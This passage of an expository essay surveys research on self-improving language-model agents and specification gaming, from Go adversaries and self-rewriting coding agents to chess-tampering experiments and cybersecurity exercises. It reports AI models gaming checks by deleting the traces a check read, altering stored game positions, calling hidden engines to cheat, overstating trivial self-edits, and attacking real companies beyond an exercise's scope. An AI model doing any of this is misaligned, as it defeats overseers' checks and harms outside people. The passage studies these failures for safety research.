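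*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) presents a hybrid of convolutional and transformer networks that was more robust on a set of ring positions but, according to Tseng and colleagues, still vulnerable. Both KataGo studies also recommend training against a varied population of opponents. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, in experiments on a different two-player game, such methods made programs harder to exploit than training alone did. An opponent trained specifically to beat them still won more than half its games against each program.

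An evaluator for a self-improving system should therefore include opponents trained to make the system fail, and should train new ones after each major change. The computing power these opponents need to succeed is a useful measure of robustness. Even a long unsuccessful search would not prove that no weakness exists. People had used KataGo as a partner and teacher since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring.

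### Playing with fewer pieces

Games can also help show how large an advantage in resources people would need to make up for weaker play in a conflict with a more capable AI. In chess, a stronger player can give odds by starting without some pieces. In 2023, an amateur who put their own rating at about 1100 played Stockfish at odds and reported on LessWrong that it was beatable without its queen.

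An 1100-rated amateur would expect to score about one point in a million games from the normal starting position against an engine rated 3500 on the same scale, an invented but reasonable figure. Scoring evenly at queen odds would mean the queen was worth about 2,400 rating points. The amateur concluded that intelligence helps a lot but does not guarantee victory against superior resources.

Several readers objected that Stockfish plays odds games badly for its strength. It chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies, so when it is behind it defends instead of setting traps that only a weak player would fall into. Its developers also tune it for normal games, in which it almost never starts a queen down. Human grandmasters adapt better. Aman Hambleton reached a rating of 2100 on Chess.com while giving up his queen for a pawn within the first few moves of every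 game, and Hikaru Nakamura reached 2500 in a similar challenge. These games were fast, however, and losing the queen for a pawn and a misplaced enemy king is a smaller handicap than starting without it.

Programs can also learn to adapt to their opponents. KataGo plays some training games in which one side has up to eight times as much search as the other and both sides know it, so it learns to aim for positions where the weaker side is likely to make mistakes. One commenter reported that KataGo on an ordinary computer could give the world's best players three or four stones and still have an even game. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program for simple forms of poker that studies an opponent's earlier hands and learns to exploit their mistakes, while remaining competitive against nearly perfect play. Results with standard Stockfish therefore underestimate what a program trained to play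 weaker opponents could do.

Better play can also make up for having less computing power. AlphaGo Zero used 4 specialised chips to beat AlphaGo Lee, which used 48, by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, although its network needs far more calculation for each position. The ring adversary beat KataGo in most games with about one seventeen-thousandth as many search visits, and searching more did not improve its results. It relied on knowing one weakness, which also let a human expert win when the program started with nine extra stones.

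None of these results measures how far greater intelligence can make up for fewer resources outside games. Chess rules fix each side's starting pieces, whereas an AI that expected a conflict could try to gather resources first, find allies or hide. Chess players also take turns, so a program that thinks a thousand times faster still gets only one move for each of its opponent's. The advantage of greater intelligence also depends on how complex the game is. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player.

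## Experiments on language-model agents that rewrite themselves

AlphaZero could change only its network's weights. An agent built on a language model combines the model with an ordinary program that gives the model instructions and tools and runs it repeatedly. The program and instructions are text that the model can edit, so the agent can rewrite most of itself, usually without changing the model's weights.

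Most experiments on these agents use some version of the same loop.

1. The system picks an existing version of the agent.
2. The language model reads that version's code or instructions, often with a record of earlier results, and writes a change.
3. A test scores the changed version.
4. The system keeps the change or drops it, and the loop starts again.

Suppose an agent that repairs software can only replace whole files and often loses lines from long ones. It might write itself a tool that replaces a single line, solve 26 of 100 test problems instead of 20, and keep the tool. The agent has then rewritten part of its own procedure, which goes beyond tuning parameters. Samuel never got his checkers program to invent its own features, and every edit to EURISKO's main control loop caused bugs, but a modern language model routinely makes both kinds of change.

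### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. Its system changes a coding agent and then tests how many programming problems the new version solves.

The first agent was deliberately simple, combining Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system chose a parent from an archive of earlier versions. The parent analyzed its own test logs, proposed a new feature and added it to its code. The new version joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

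The archive helps the system avoid getting stuck the way Samuel's checkers program did. A version with a low score may contain a tool that becomes valuable two changes later. The system therefore favours parents with high scores and parents with few offspring. Suppose it weights each version by its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. A version that scores 0.50 and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.05. One that scores 0.40 and has one offspring gets 0.20, so the system picks the lower-scoring version four times as often.

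On SWE-bench, a set of faults from real Python projects, the agents' score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had acquired better editing tools, a way to manage very long inputs and a way to review proposed solutions.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with two reduced ones. In one, the original agent wrote every change, so better agents were never used to improve their successors. The other kept no archive, so each version built only on the latest one. Both did worse than the full system. The first comparison is good evidence of recursion, since it suggests that agents better at solving the problems were also better at modifying agents. But it comes from programming, where both tasks need much the same skill.

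The agent could edit its tools, instructions and workflow, but not the language model, the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The gains therefore came from better use of an unchanged model. The loop could in principle include retraining the model, but Zhang and colleagues left this for later because of the cost and complexity.

Even with a fixed benchmark, an agent may be able to defeat checks that depend on its own code. In a separate test, the researchers asked the system to stop its language model from claiming to have used tools it had not used. One variant raised its score by removing the traces the check relied on, without correcting the fault. Like EURISKO's rule H59, it succeeded because it could write to records the evaluator read. Locking the evaluator's code would not have prevented this, because the evidence it examined came from the program under test.

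*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes later systems that vary this design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of a version's whole line of descendants. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem. Such an agent can use a change before it has been scored on any benchmark.

### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

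The Darwin Gödel Machine still relies on handwritten code that turns past results into an instruction for the next change. This works for a coding agent, but getting better at writing poetry does not make an agent better at editing its own program. In *Hyperagents*, first released in March, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made the improvement procedure editable as well.

A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent performs tasks such as reviewing a paper, and the meta agent modifies the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent received little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. The language model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed. In the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents was also fixed.

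The researchers ran each method five times, for 100 rounds each time, on two tasks together. In one, the agent predicted whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. In the other, it wrote a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. During the search, the reward function had to make the robot walk forward. For the final test, the agent had to write a new reward function that made the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives median scores on tests that the agents had not seen.

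| Method | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, unchanged | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| The same, adapted by hand to each task | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 in paper review exaggerates the gain in judgement. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. One later version accepted 94 per cent of the papers and was right 52 per cent of the time, so a score of about 0.5 requires no skill at reviewing. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted system was too small to be statistically significant. But they reached that level without anybody adapting them, and their rewards almost always made the robot jump, whereas the hand-adapted system's rewards often only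 made it stand tall.

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which had gained 24 percentage points on the 50 tasks used during its search but only 16.5 on the full benchmark. Such a gap is expected when a search picks the best of many versions, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improvement procedure had improved. They gave hyperagents from the paper and robot runs an unfamiliar job, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the meta agent, the part that makes changes, and let it generate new task agents for 50 rounds. The best ones reached a median accuracy of 0.63, compared with 0 when the original meta agent did the same work. The improvement came mainly from the meta agent, since moving it alone to the new job gave a gain of 0.62, compared with 0.10 for moving only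 the task agent.

The transferred meta agents had written code to track performance across versions and to keep notes. After the version that accepted 94 per cent of papers, one agent wrote in its notes that an earlier overcorrection had caused the failure, and it set out stricter criteria for rejection. Both features are useful for almost any task, which probably explains why they transferred.

The advantage of earlier experience was mostly a head start. After 200 rounds in which the whole hyperagent could keep improving, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 0.64 and those without it reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not claim to have shown self-accelerating or unlimited improvement.

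The researchers ran the agents' code in isolated containers with no general network access and with limits on time, memory and computing power. They logged every change and result, kept people in charge of the experiments, and withheld the final test tasks from the agents. Withholding the tests prevents an agent from learning the answers, but the researchers acknowledge that it does not stop the agent from gaming the scores it sees during the search.

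The researchers warn that systems like this could change faster than people can audit them, and that isolation and controlled testing may become inadequate as the systems grow more capable. They see the fixed outer loop as both a safeguard and a limitation. They have preliminary results on letting agents change how parents are chosen, and suggest letting agents edit the evaluation too. Making the evaluation editable would remove a protection that their earlier system already needed, since one of its variants had learned to defeat a check through its logs alone.

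### Giving a self-improving agent values

An agent can try to raise a benchmark score in many ways, such as replacing an algorithm or tuning it. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (November 2026), Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen studied whether a short statement of values affects these choices.

Researchers gave Claude Opus 5 one of four statements based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. "Openness" told it to prefer bold changes, and "conservation" told it to take small, well-tested steps. "Self-enhancement" emphasised beating existing records, while "self-transcendence" emphasised serving everyone the work reaches and taking no more than a fair share of computing resources. One control group was told it had no inherent values, and the other received a placebo text of similar length about evening light, birdsong and an old wooden bench.

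The agents wrote programs for six tasks: packing circles into a square, drawing a polygon around some points while avoiding others, matching product records, finding formulas that fit data, and playing the games 2048 and SZ-Tetris. They did 10 runs per task in each condition, for a total of 360 runs. Each run had 15 rounds of up to 30 minutes.

An agent could edit its program, tools and notes. The researchers kept the language model, the scoring and the safety rules fixed, and restored their original values before every round. A separate program scored the results on data outside the agent's workspace, so the agent could not manipulate its score the way the Darwin Gödel Machine's variant had.

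Liang and colleagues measured effects with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)

Here X is the score of a randomly chosen run with a given value statement, and Y is the score of a randomly chosen run without values. If there are no ties, a δ of +0.38 means that the run with values wins about 69 per cent of comparisons and loses 31 per cent. The table gives the average scores at 2048 and the effects over all six tasks, which were calculated after the researchers put the scores on a common scale.

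| Instruction | Effect over six tasks | Average score at 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.38 | 120,805 |
| Conservation | −0.27 | 113,244 |
| Self-enhancement | +0.08 | 132,455 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.16 | 78,627 |
| Placebo | −0.06 | 103,561 |
| No values | – | 126,177 |

Openness runs had the highest average score in every task except 2048. In the polygon task, every openness run beat every conservation run. All the openness programs searched freely over cells of the plane, while all the conservation programs kept a method that works column by column. In SZ-Tetris, a version of Tetris with only the two zigzag pieces, openness programs cleared 223 rows on average and programs without values cleared 200, but the difference was not statistically significant.

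In the game 2048, a player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 board to merge equal ones. The agent wrote the entire playing program, which could use one second of computing time per game. Runs with the self-transcendence value scored 38 per cent below runs without values. One possible reason is the value's advice to use no more than a fair share of a machine. A program that followed this advice would look ahead less and score lower, so the lower score would mean the value was working as written. Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

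The placebo also scored 18 per cent below the runs without values, with a p value of 0.037. The researchers made 30 such comparisons of final scores without correcting for their number, so one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance. The result for self-transcendence, with a p value below 0.001, is much stronger evidence of a real effect.

Values had less influence when the agent had less to decide. In another version of the 2048 task, the researchers supplied a fixed search engine and let the agent adjust only its settings. The gap between the highest and lowest average fell from 1.81 to 0.70 standard deviations. A value statement may therefore seem almost irrelevant in a prototype that can only tune parameters, even if it would strongly affect an agent that chooses its own methods.

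The researchers also let agents edit their values, but only in the polygon task. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages shrank by about two thirds, from 60,383 points to 20,391. Results got worse for openness and better for conservation. In a preliminary reading of the edited statements, the researchers found that most had grown to several times their original length and become highly specific to the task.

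This looks like a loss of the original values, although the measurement is indirect. Two agents can get similar scores while valuing different things, and a conservative agent can learn a good method without becoming less cautious. Still, within 15 rounds, the statements that agents could edit had become mostly advice on polygons. A designer who wants a value statement to last should restore it from a copy the agent cannot reach, as the main experiment did.

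The effects also depended on the model. With Claude Sonnet, a cheaper model, openness still beat conservation, but with the even cheaper Haiku the two were close and neither improved much. A prototype built on a weak model might not have shown the effect.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (November 2026), Stroganov gave language models more control over their instructions and used no external test. Each of six models started with an empty system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation). The model could draft a new prompt, try it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt it, reject it or declare that no further change was needed.

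The models ran under three kinds of directive. Under the first, the model was to become better by its own definition; under the second, it was to make itself happier; the third set no goal. There were three runs for each combination, 54 in total. Most runs could continue for up to 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101. The models' weights never changed, nor did any hidden instructions from the companies that run them.

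Whether a run stopped depended mostly on the model. The table also gives the share of drafts each model rejected and the results of a later audit of the changes it adopted when asked to become better.

| Model | Runs that stopped, out of 9 | Drafts rejected | Audit: new version better | Old version better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
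| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The directive affected whether some models stopped. Grok-4 stopped in all six runs with no goal or the happiness goal, but in none of the three with the goal of becoming better. GPT-5.1 always stopped when it had no goal but never when it had the happiness goal. In the happiness runs, it kept adding permissions to feel glad or relax, and one prompt reached 2,813 words.

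The models that kept going often described small edits as major advances. Grok-4 once added the words "health literacy" to a list and called the result a genuine step forward. GPT-4o swapped adjectives and section titles but otherwise left the structure unchanged. In 631 notes and explanations from the improvement runs, no model considered that a difference between two versions might be due to chance, although the models usually judged each change from a single conversation per test.

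For the audit, Stroganov took questions that the models had used in their own tests. The model answered each question once with the old prompt and once with the new one. Using the old prompt, it then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each answer. It judged every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and a preference counted only if the model chose the same answer both times.

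Most of Claude's successes came from its first change. The two Claude models made only three later changes in the improvement runs. Of the six comparisons that tested these changes, two showed an improvement, two showed a decline and two showed no clear difference. Even the first change was unreliable: across all the audited models, the first prompt beat an empty one in only 9 of 16 comparisons. Stopping early may therefore have been wise, but it does not show that the Claude models were good at improving themselves.

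GPT-4o's preference reversed with the order of the answers in all 20 comparisons, so it was evidently choosing by position. If it had chosen at random each time, its two verdicts would have agreed in about half of the comparisons, and the chance of 20 reversals would have been about one in a million. Its prompts may have made no difference, or it may have been unable to recognise one. A different judge could have helped to decide between these explanations.

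### Why stable wording is not stable behaviour

Words about values mostly persisted in these runs. Clarity, curiosity and honesty, including related terms such as accuracy, appeared in most of each model's nine runs, and GPT-4o kept this shared vocabulary through 101 versions. No model wrote itself a value favouring deception, manipulation or power. However, 22 of the 54 runs lost their words for at least one of honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty.

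A prompt is only one influence on what a model does. New instructions about warmth or confidence can change how a model interprets "be honest", even if that sentence stays in the prompt. An agent can also stop following a sentence without deleting it. Removing words doesn't always change behaviour either. Claude Sonnet cut one happiness prompt from 269 words to 8, dropping any mention of helpfulness, and found no loss of ability in its own tests.

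The lasting words also have a simple explanation that does not depend on self-modification. The model that wrote version 100 had the same weights as the one that wrote version 1. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without the rewriting loop, each model's answers were closer to its own final prompts than to the other models' final prompts. Each model's training probably led it to produce similar words at every step, much as the rules of Go gave AlphaZero the same goal in every game. The study therefore gives little information about a system that can retrain itself.

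The study is so small that one different outcome would shift a model's stopping rate under one directive by 33 percentage points. Stroganov also discloses that Claude helped write the paper and may have biased it. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other models from 2025, so the stopping rates should not be taken to describe the leading models at the end of 2026. The distinction between wording and behaviour also applies to newer models.

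### Drift without an intention to change

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, looked for unwanted changes in agents' behaviour. They considered four ways an agent can change as it gains experience: training its model further, storing memories, making or adopting tools, and reorganising its workflow. They found that accumulated memories could weaken an agent's safety behaviour and that agents could introduce security flaws through the tools they made or reused. Agents built on leading models of the time had these problems too.

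One illustration is a customer-service agent that remembers which past actions earned good ratings. If refunds earned them, the agent may begin to offer refunds to people who never asked. The change is in the agent's memory and how the agent uses it. Nobody has edited its instructions, so a search of them for words about honesty or good service would find nothing wrong.

The study supports a broad definition of self-modification, because an agent whose code and instructions are locked can still change its behaviour by keeping notes. The hyperagents' notes helped them improve, but notes could also preserve a bad habit.

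### SAHOO, a proposed alarm for drift

In *SAHOO* (March 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues proposed a safeguard that measures change during the loop and stops the loop when the change becomes too large. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, with 63 tasks each in programming, school mathematics and truthful answering. In each cycle, the system evaluated the model's response and used the result to write a prompt for a better one. The language model itself did not change.

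The main measure, the Goal Drift Index, compares a response with the one from the start of the process:

GDI = 0.38 · semantic + 0.12 · lexical + 0.21 · structural + 0.29 · distributional

The semantic term measures the distance between numerical representations of the two responses' meanings. The lexical term compares their words, and the structural term compares features such as length and lists. The distributional term tracks how a collection of recent responses has shifted. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and a threshold of 0.44 from a small set of examples that people labelled for drift.

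The loop stops if the index exceeds the threshold, if the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high, or if quality barely changes for three cycles. It also stops if a response violates all of its explicit constraints, such as a ban on invented facts.

The quality score rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in programming and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics. In truthful answering, it rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and there were 170 constraint violations, including 91 fabrications. The other two areas had none. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.36 in all three areas.

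The experiment had no comparison group without the safeguards, so it cannot show that they reduced drift. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many tasks settled down before the limit of 20 cycles, reporting 173 of 189 (91.5 per cent) in one place and 27.5 per cent in another.

A more basic weakness of the index is that it measures how different a response is, not whether the difference matters. For example, inserting "not" into "the bridge is safe to cross" reverses the advice, while expanding that short sentence into a long list of reasons leaves the advice unchanged.

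| Change | Semantic | Lexical | Structural | Distributional | GDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "not" | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Expand into a list | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The system would stop after the harmless expansion but not after the reversal. A factual check might catch the reversal, but someone would have to write that check. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on explicit constraints and would not reveal a goal that was wrong from the start. They also doubt that human oversight would remain effective against highly capable or deceptive systems. The index is more useful for prompting human review than for testing whether an agent has kept its values.

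### Comparing the measures of value stability

These studies use "improvement", "values" and "drift" for quite different measurements. The table lists what each study measured and a failure that its measure could miss.

| Study | Measurement | Failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies by Zhang and colleagues | Scores on tasks | Harmful behaviour that the tasks do not exercise |
| Liang and colleagues | Scores and code under different value statements | An agent that scores well but ignores its values |
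| Stroganov | Words in prompts, and the model's own choice between answers | Changed behaviour that the same model cannot recognise |
| Shao and colleagues | Safety of behaviour as the agent gains experience | Changes in situations outside the tests |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Distance from the first response, and explicit constraints | A small edit that reverses the meaning |

Shao and colleagues come closest to measuring value stability, because they examine what the agent does. But behaviour can also change because an agent has lost a skill or misunderstood a request. A good test would therefore measure ability and values separately, much as the CoinRun experiments distinguished a wrong goal from incompetence. For an agent that handles refunds, the test could check whether the agent can work out who qualifies and whether it refuses those who do not.

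Researchers could add such a test to any of these loops. They would choose the cases before the run, keep them where the agent could not read or edit them, and have someone other than the agent judge the answers. To learn whether self-modification caused a change, they would also need runs in which the agent did the same work but could not modify itself.

The number of cases matters, because drift may be slow. Suppose the first version refuses 95 per cent of improper requests and the twentieth refuses 90 per cent. With 100 requests for each version, the standard error of the difference is about

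√(0.95 × 0.05/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/100) ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 percentage points, so a drop of 5 points could easily be luck. With 1,000 requests each, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points and the drop is clear. Comparing each version only with the one before it would still miss the change, because the average loss per step is about a quarter of a point. The comparison has to go back to the first version, as it does in SAHOO.

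## Observed behaviour: general models given a game or a sealed test

Some of the agents that rewrote themselves raised their scores without doing better work. A language model that doesn't modify itself can do the same if its environment allows it, and researchers have again used chess to test for this.

Stockfish and a general language model can both be given the same narrow task, playing chess, but Stockfish is the narrower system. It represents chess positions and chooses only among legal moves. A language model can also represent computers, opponents and anything else its training text describes. It has to work out the legal moves for itself, and may get them wrong. If an experimenter has it enter moves by typing commands, it can also type any other command the computer accepts. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, accordingly sorts studies by type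 of agent and notes that language models raise their own evaluation problems.

Whatever game it plays, a general model can represent the world beyond the board and act on it, as Omohundro's imagined chess robot could.

### The Palisade experiment

In early 2025, Alexander Bondarenko, Denis Volk, Dmitrii Volkov and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the offensive capabilities of AI, tested how language models behave in a game they have almost no chance of winning. Seven models each played hundreds of trials against the chess engine Stockfish. Each model had a text box to reason in before acting, which the researchers could read. TIME reported the results.

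OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37 per cent of its trials, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 11 per cent. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 per cent of its trials, or about one in six of those in which it tried. In one losing position, it wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the stored position in its own favour, and its opponent resigned.

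The other five models did not try this unprompted. Two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so after the researchers dropped hints.

These rates are approximate. Volkov told TIME that o1-preview had tampered more often in preliminary tests, which the team left out of the results, and that OpenAI may have tightened the model's safeguards since then. R1 became so popular during the study that its service was unstable, and the researchers could not give it as much reasoning time.

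Ladish's explanation was that reinforcement learning on hard problems trains models to be "relentless". Both models that tampered had learned to reason through such training, but so had o1 and o3-mini, which never tampered. So either this training is not enough by itself to cause tampering, or later training can suppress it. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the company had changed its newer models' behaviour in general or only blocked this kind of trick.

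### What the instructions left out

The prompt set the model the task of winning against a powerful chess engine. It included the command for submitting moves and an invitation to look around first. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the researchers thought the word "powerful" might have been enough to trigger o1-preview's behaviour.

The biologist Carl Bergstrom objected that it was "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating when it used the moves available to it. López reported the objection in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* and added that the researchers may not have properly told the models to keep to legal moves. A person given these instructions might reasonably take them for a test of lateral thinking. The game was not part of a tournament, and Klein noted in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*,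 a Chess.com article, that nothing was at stake.

The objection is a good reason not to read dishonesty into the result, but it is a weaker argument against the researchers' own description, specification gaming. They wanted a game of chess but asked for a win, and people will often give agents instructions with gaps like this one. The ambiguity also doesn't explain why o1-preview and o1 behaved so differently with the same prompt, unless they interpreted it differently.

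### Offering a legitimate way to win

The Palisade models could only tamper or lose, so Gerson and Aditya adapted the experiment to add a third option. Their models played chess and a version of noughts and crosses on a 6-by-6 board, where four in a row wins. In the second game, a win earned 10 points, and a draw or a loss lost the model 1 point. The model could also exchange h points for a hint, which gave an optimal next move, so a win with one hint was worth 10 − h.

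Each model first read the game's code, which gave it a chance to find the loopholes, and played a practice game it was bound to lose. A model that maximized only points and treated tampering as certain to work would tamper whenever a hint deducted any points. A model that would never tamper would take a hint for any deduction below 11 points, because at 11 a win with a hint scores −1, the same as a loss.

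GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro fell in between. With 20 runs at each price, the share of runs in which they chose the hint over tampering fell roughly in a straight line as the price rose. They behaved as if they preferred not to tamper but would do so to save enough points. In both games, GPT-5 chose hints most often and Gemini 3 Pro least often. These shares exclude runs in which a model did neither, so they do not give the overall rate of tampering.

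Three weaker models, o3-mini and two versions of GPT-OSS, often bought the hint even when it cost as much as losing. They were evidently not weighing the options, so their seemingly better behaviour is poor evidence that they respected the rules.

Gerson and Aditya also restarted four of o3's runs many times from each step. Tampering became more likely after o3 tried to read the opponent's code, even though the attempt revealed nothing. They could not explain why.

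### Results with 2026 models

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer agents on ten kinds of task, including chess and Go. In the board games, the agent starts from a favourable position against another model, so an honest win looks possible. A configuration file reveals a game engine that the agent can reach. Calling the engine counts as cheating, but finding the file does not.

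| Agent | Cheating in board games | Average over ten kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% | 46% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% | 47% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% | 70% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% | 39% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 75% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 78% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the engine, but it cheated in every run of a writing test, typically by targeting another candidate's story. Claude Fable 5.1 almost never cheated at board games but always cheated when preparing documents for a client. Whether an agent cheats at chess is therefore a poor guide to whether it will cheat at other tasks.

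The rate also depends on the software around the model. When Phan and colleagues replaced the maker's agent program with a general one, Muse Spark's rate in the board games rose from 50 to 94 per cent, while Kimi K3's fell from 31 to 14 per cent.

Phan and colleagues also repeated a chess test that Dean Valentine had published the same month. In his prompt, Valentine told the models that the test measured the ability to beat the best current chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. Phan and colleagues replaced that sentence with one about playing chess with other players and kept everything else the same, including the opponent, Stockfish. In 20 games with each wording, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90 to 15 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30 per cent to zero. Even Fable's drop is unlikely to be luck, because if the wording made no difference, all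 six of its cheating games would fall under the original sentence only about 1 per cent of the time.

This supports the critics of the Palisade prompt, at least for these two models. Other agents responded much less to clearer instructions. When the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the ordinary CheatBench prompts, GPT-6 Astra's average across the ten types of task fell from 47 to 3 per cent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell only from 75 to 59. Gemini still called the engine in 87 per cent of its chess games.

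Older models cheated less on a matched set of tasks. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. They therefore cheated less partly because they were worse at exploring their surroundings.

### A test that only the prompt had sealed

In the chess experiments, researchers deliberately left open a way to bypass the game. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which someone left a bypass open by mistake and Claude models broke into real outside systems.

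All four happened in cybersecurity exercises. The model received a fictional scenario and had to retrieve secret information from a target machine. According to the prompt, the model was in a simulation with no internet access. But The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out of test* reports that a misconfiguration had left the connection open, after a miscommunication between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises. None of the prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

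Chess is closed because an engine's code allows only legal moves. These exercises had no such barrier. Everybody assumed they were closed, and the prompt contained a false statement that they were.

The seven runs involved four models and each took between 10 and 34 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company with the same name as the fictional one, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered its mistake. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The fourth case, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, was discovered later, and Anthropic has not studied it as closely.

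In July 2026, the company called the first three cases closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had changed its view and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

The best evidence for this came from restarting the runs with altered clues. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs one at a time without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped by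 luck, since it continued in most of its restarted runs.

Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, no attempt to hide evidence, and no goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was judging its own models, but METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate.

The company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. That is probably true, but isolation can also fail. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) recounts an earlier case in which OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Models can also take unauthorised actions without a false belief about their internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the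 model still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity testing for about a month. Evaluators must now use sealed environments, try to break them, and monitor the models throughout, according to Business Today's *Anthropic resumes Claude testing after real world hacks*.

It is harder to check whether newer models would behave better. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always correctly stated first that their surroundings were simulated. A safe test of how a model behaves on the real internet has to be a simulation, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently in it.

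OpenAI built a similar test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In the CheatBench board games, for example, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate was 25 per cent.

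### What this means for the imagined chess program

The Palisade study was not designed to compare the two players, but its games show that skill at chess did not lead to the tampering. Stockfish was by far the stronger player and only moved pieces, while its weaker opponent altered the record of the game. Tampering required a system that could represent the computer as well as the board and had commands for changing both. This fits the LessWrong commenter's idea of restricting what a program can represent, although Stockfish's good behaviour is unsurprising given its design.

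Neither the chess experiments nor the incidents involved self-improvement, since the models did not retrain themselves, rewrite their standing instructions or build successors. The models were also general from the start, so their behaviour cannot show whether a program that starts out like Stockfish would stay as narrow after rewriting itself many times.

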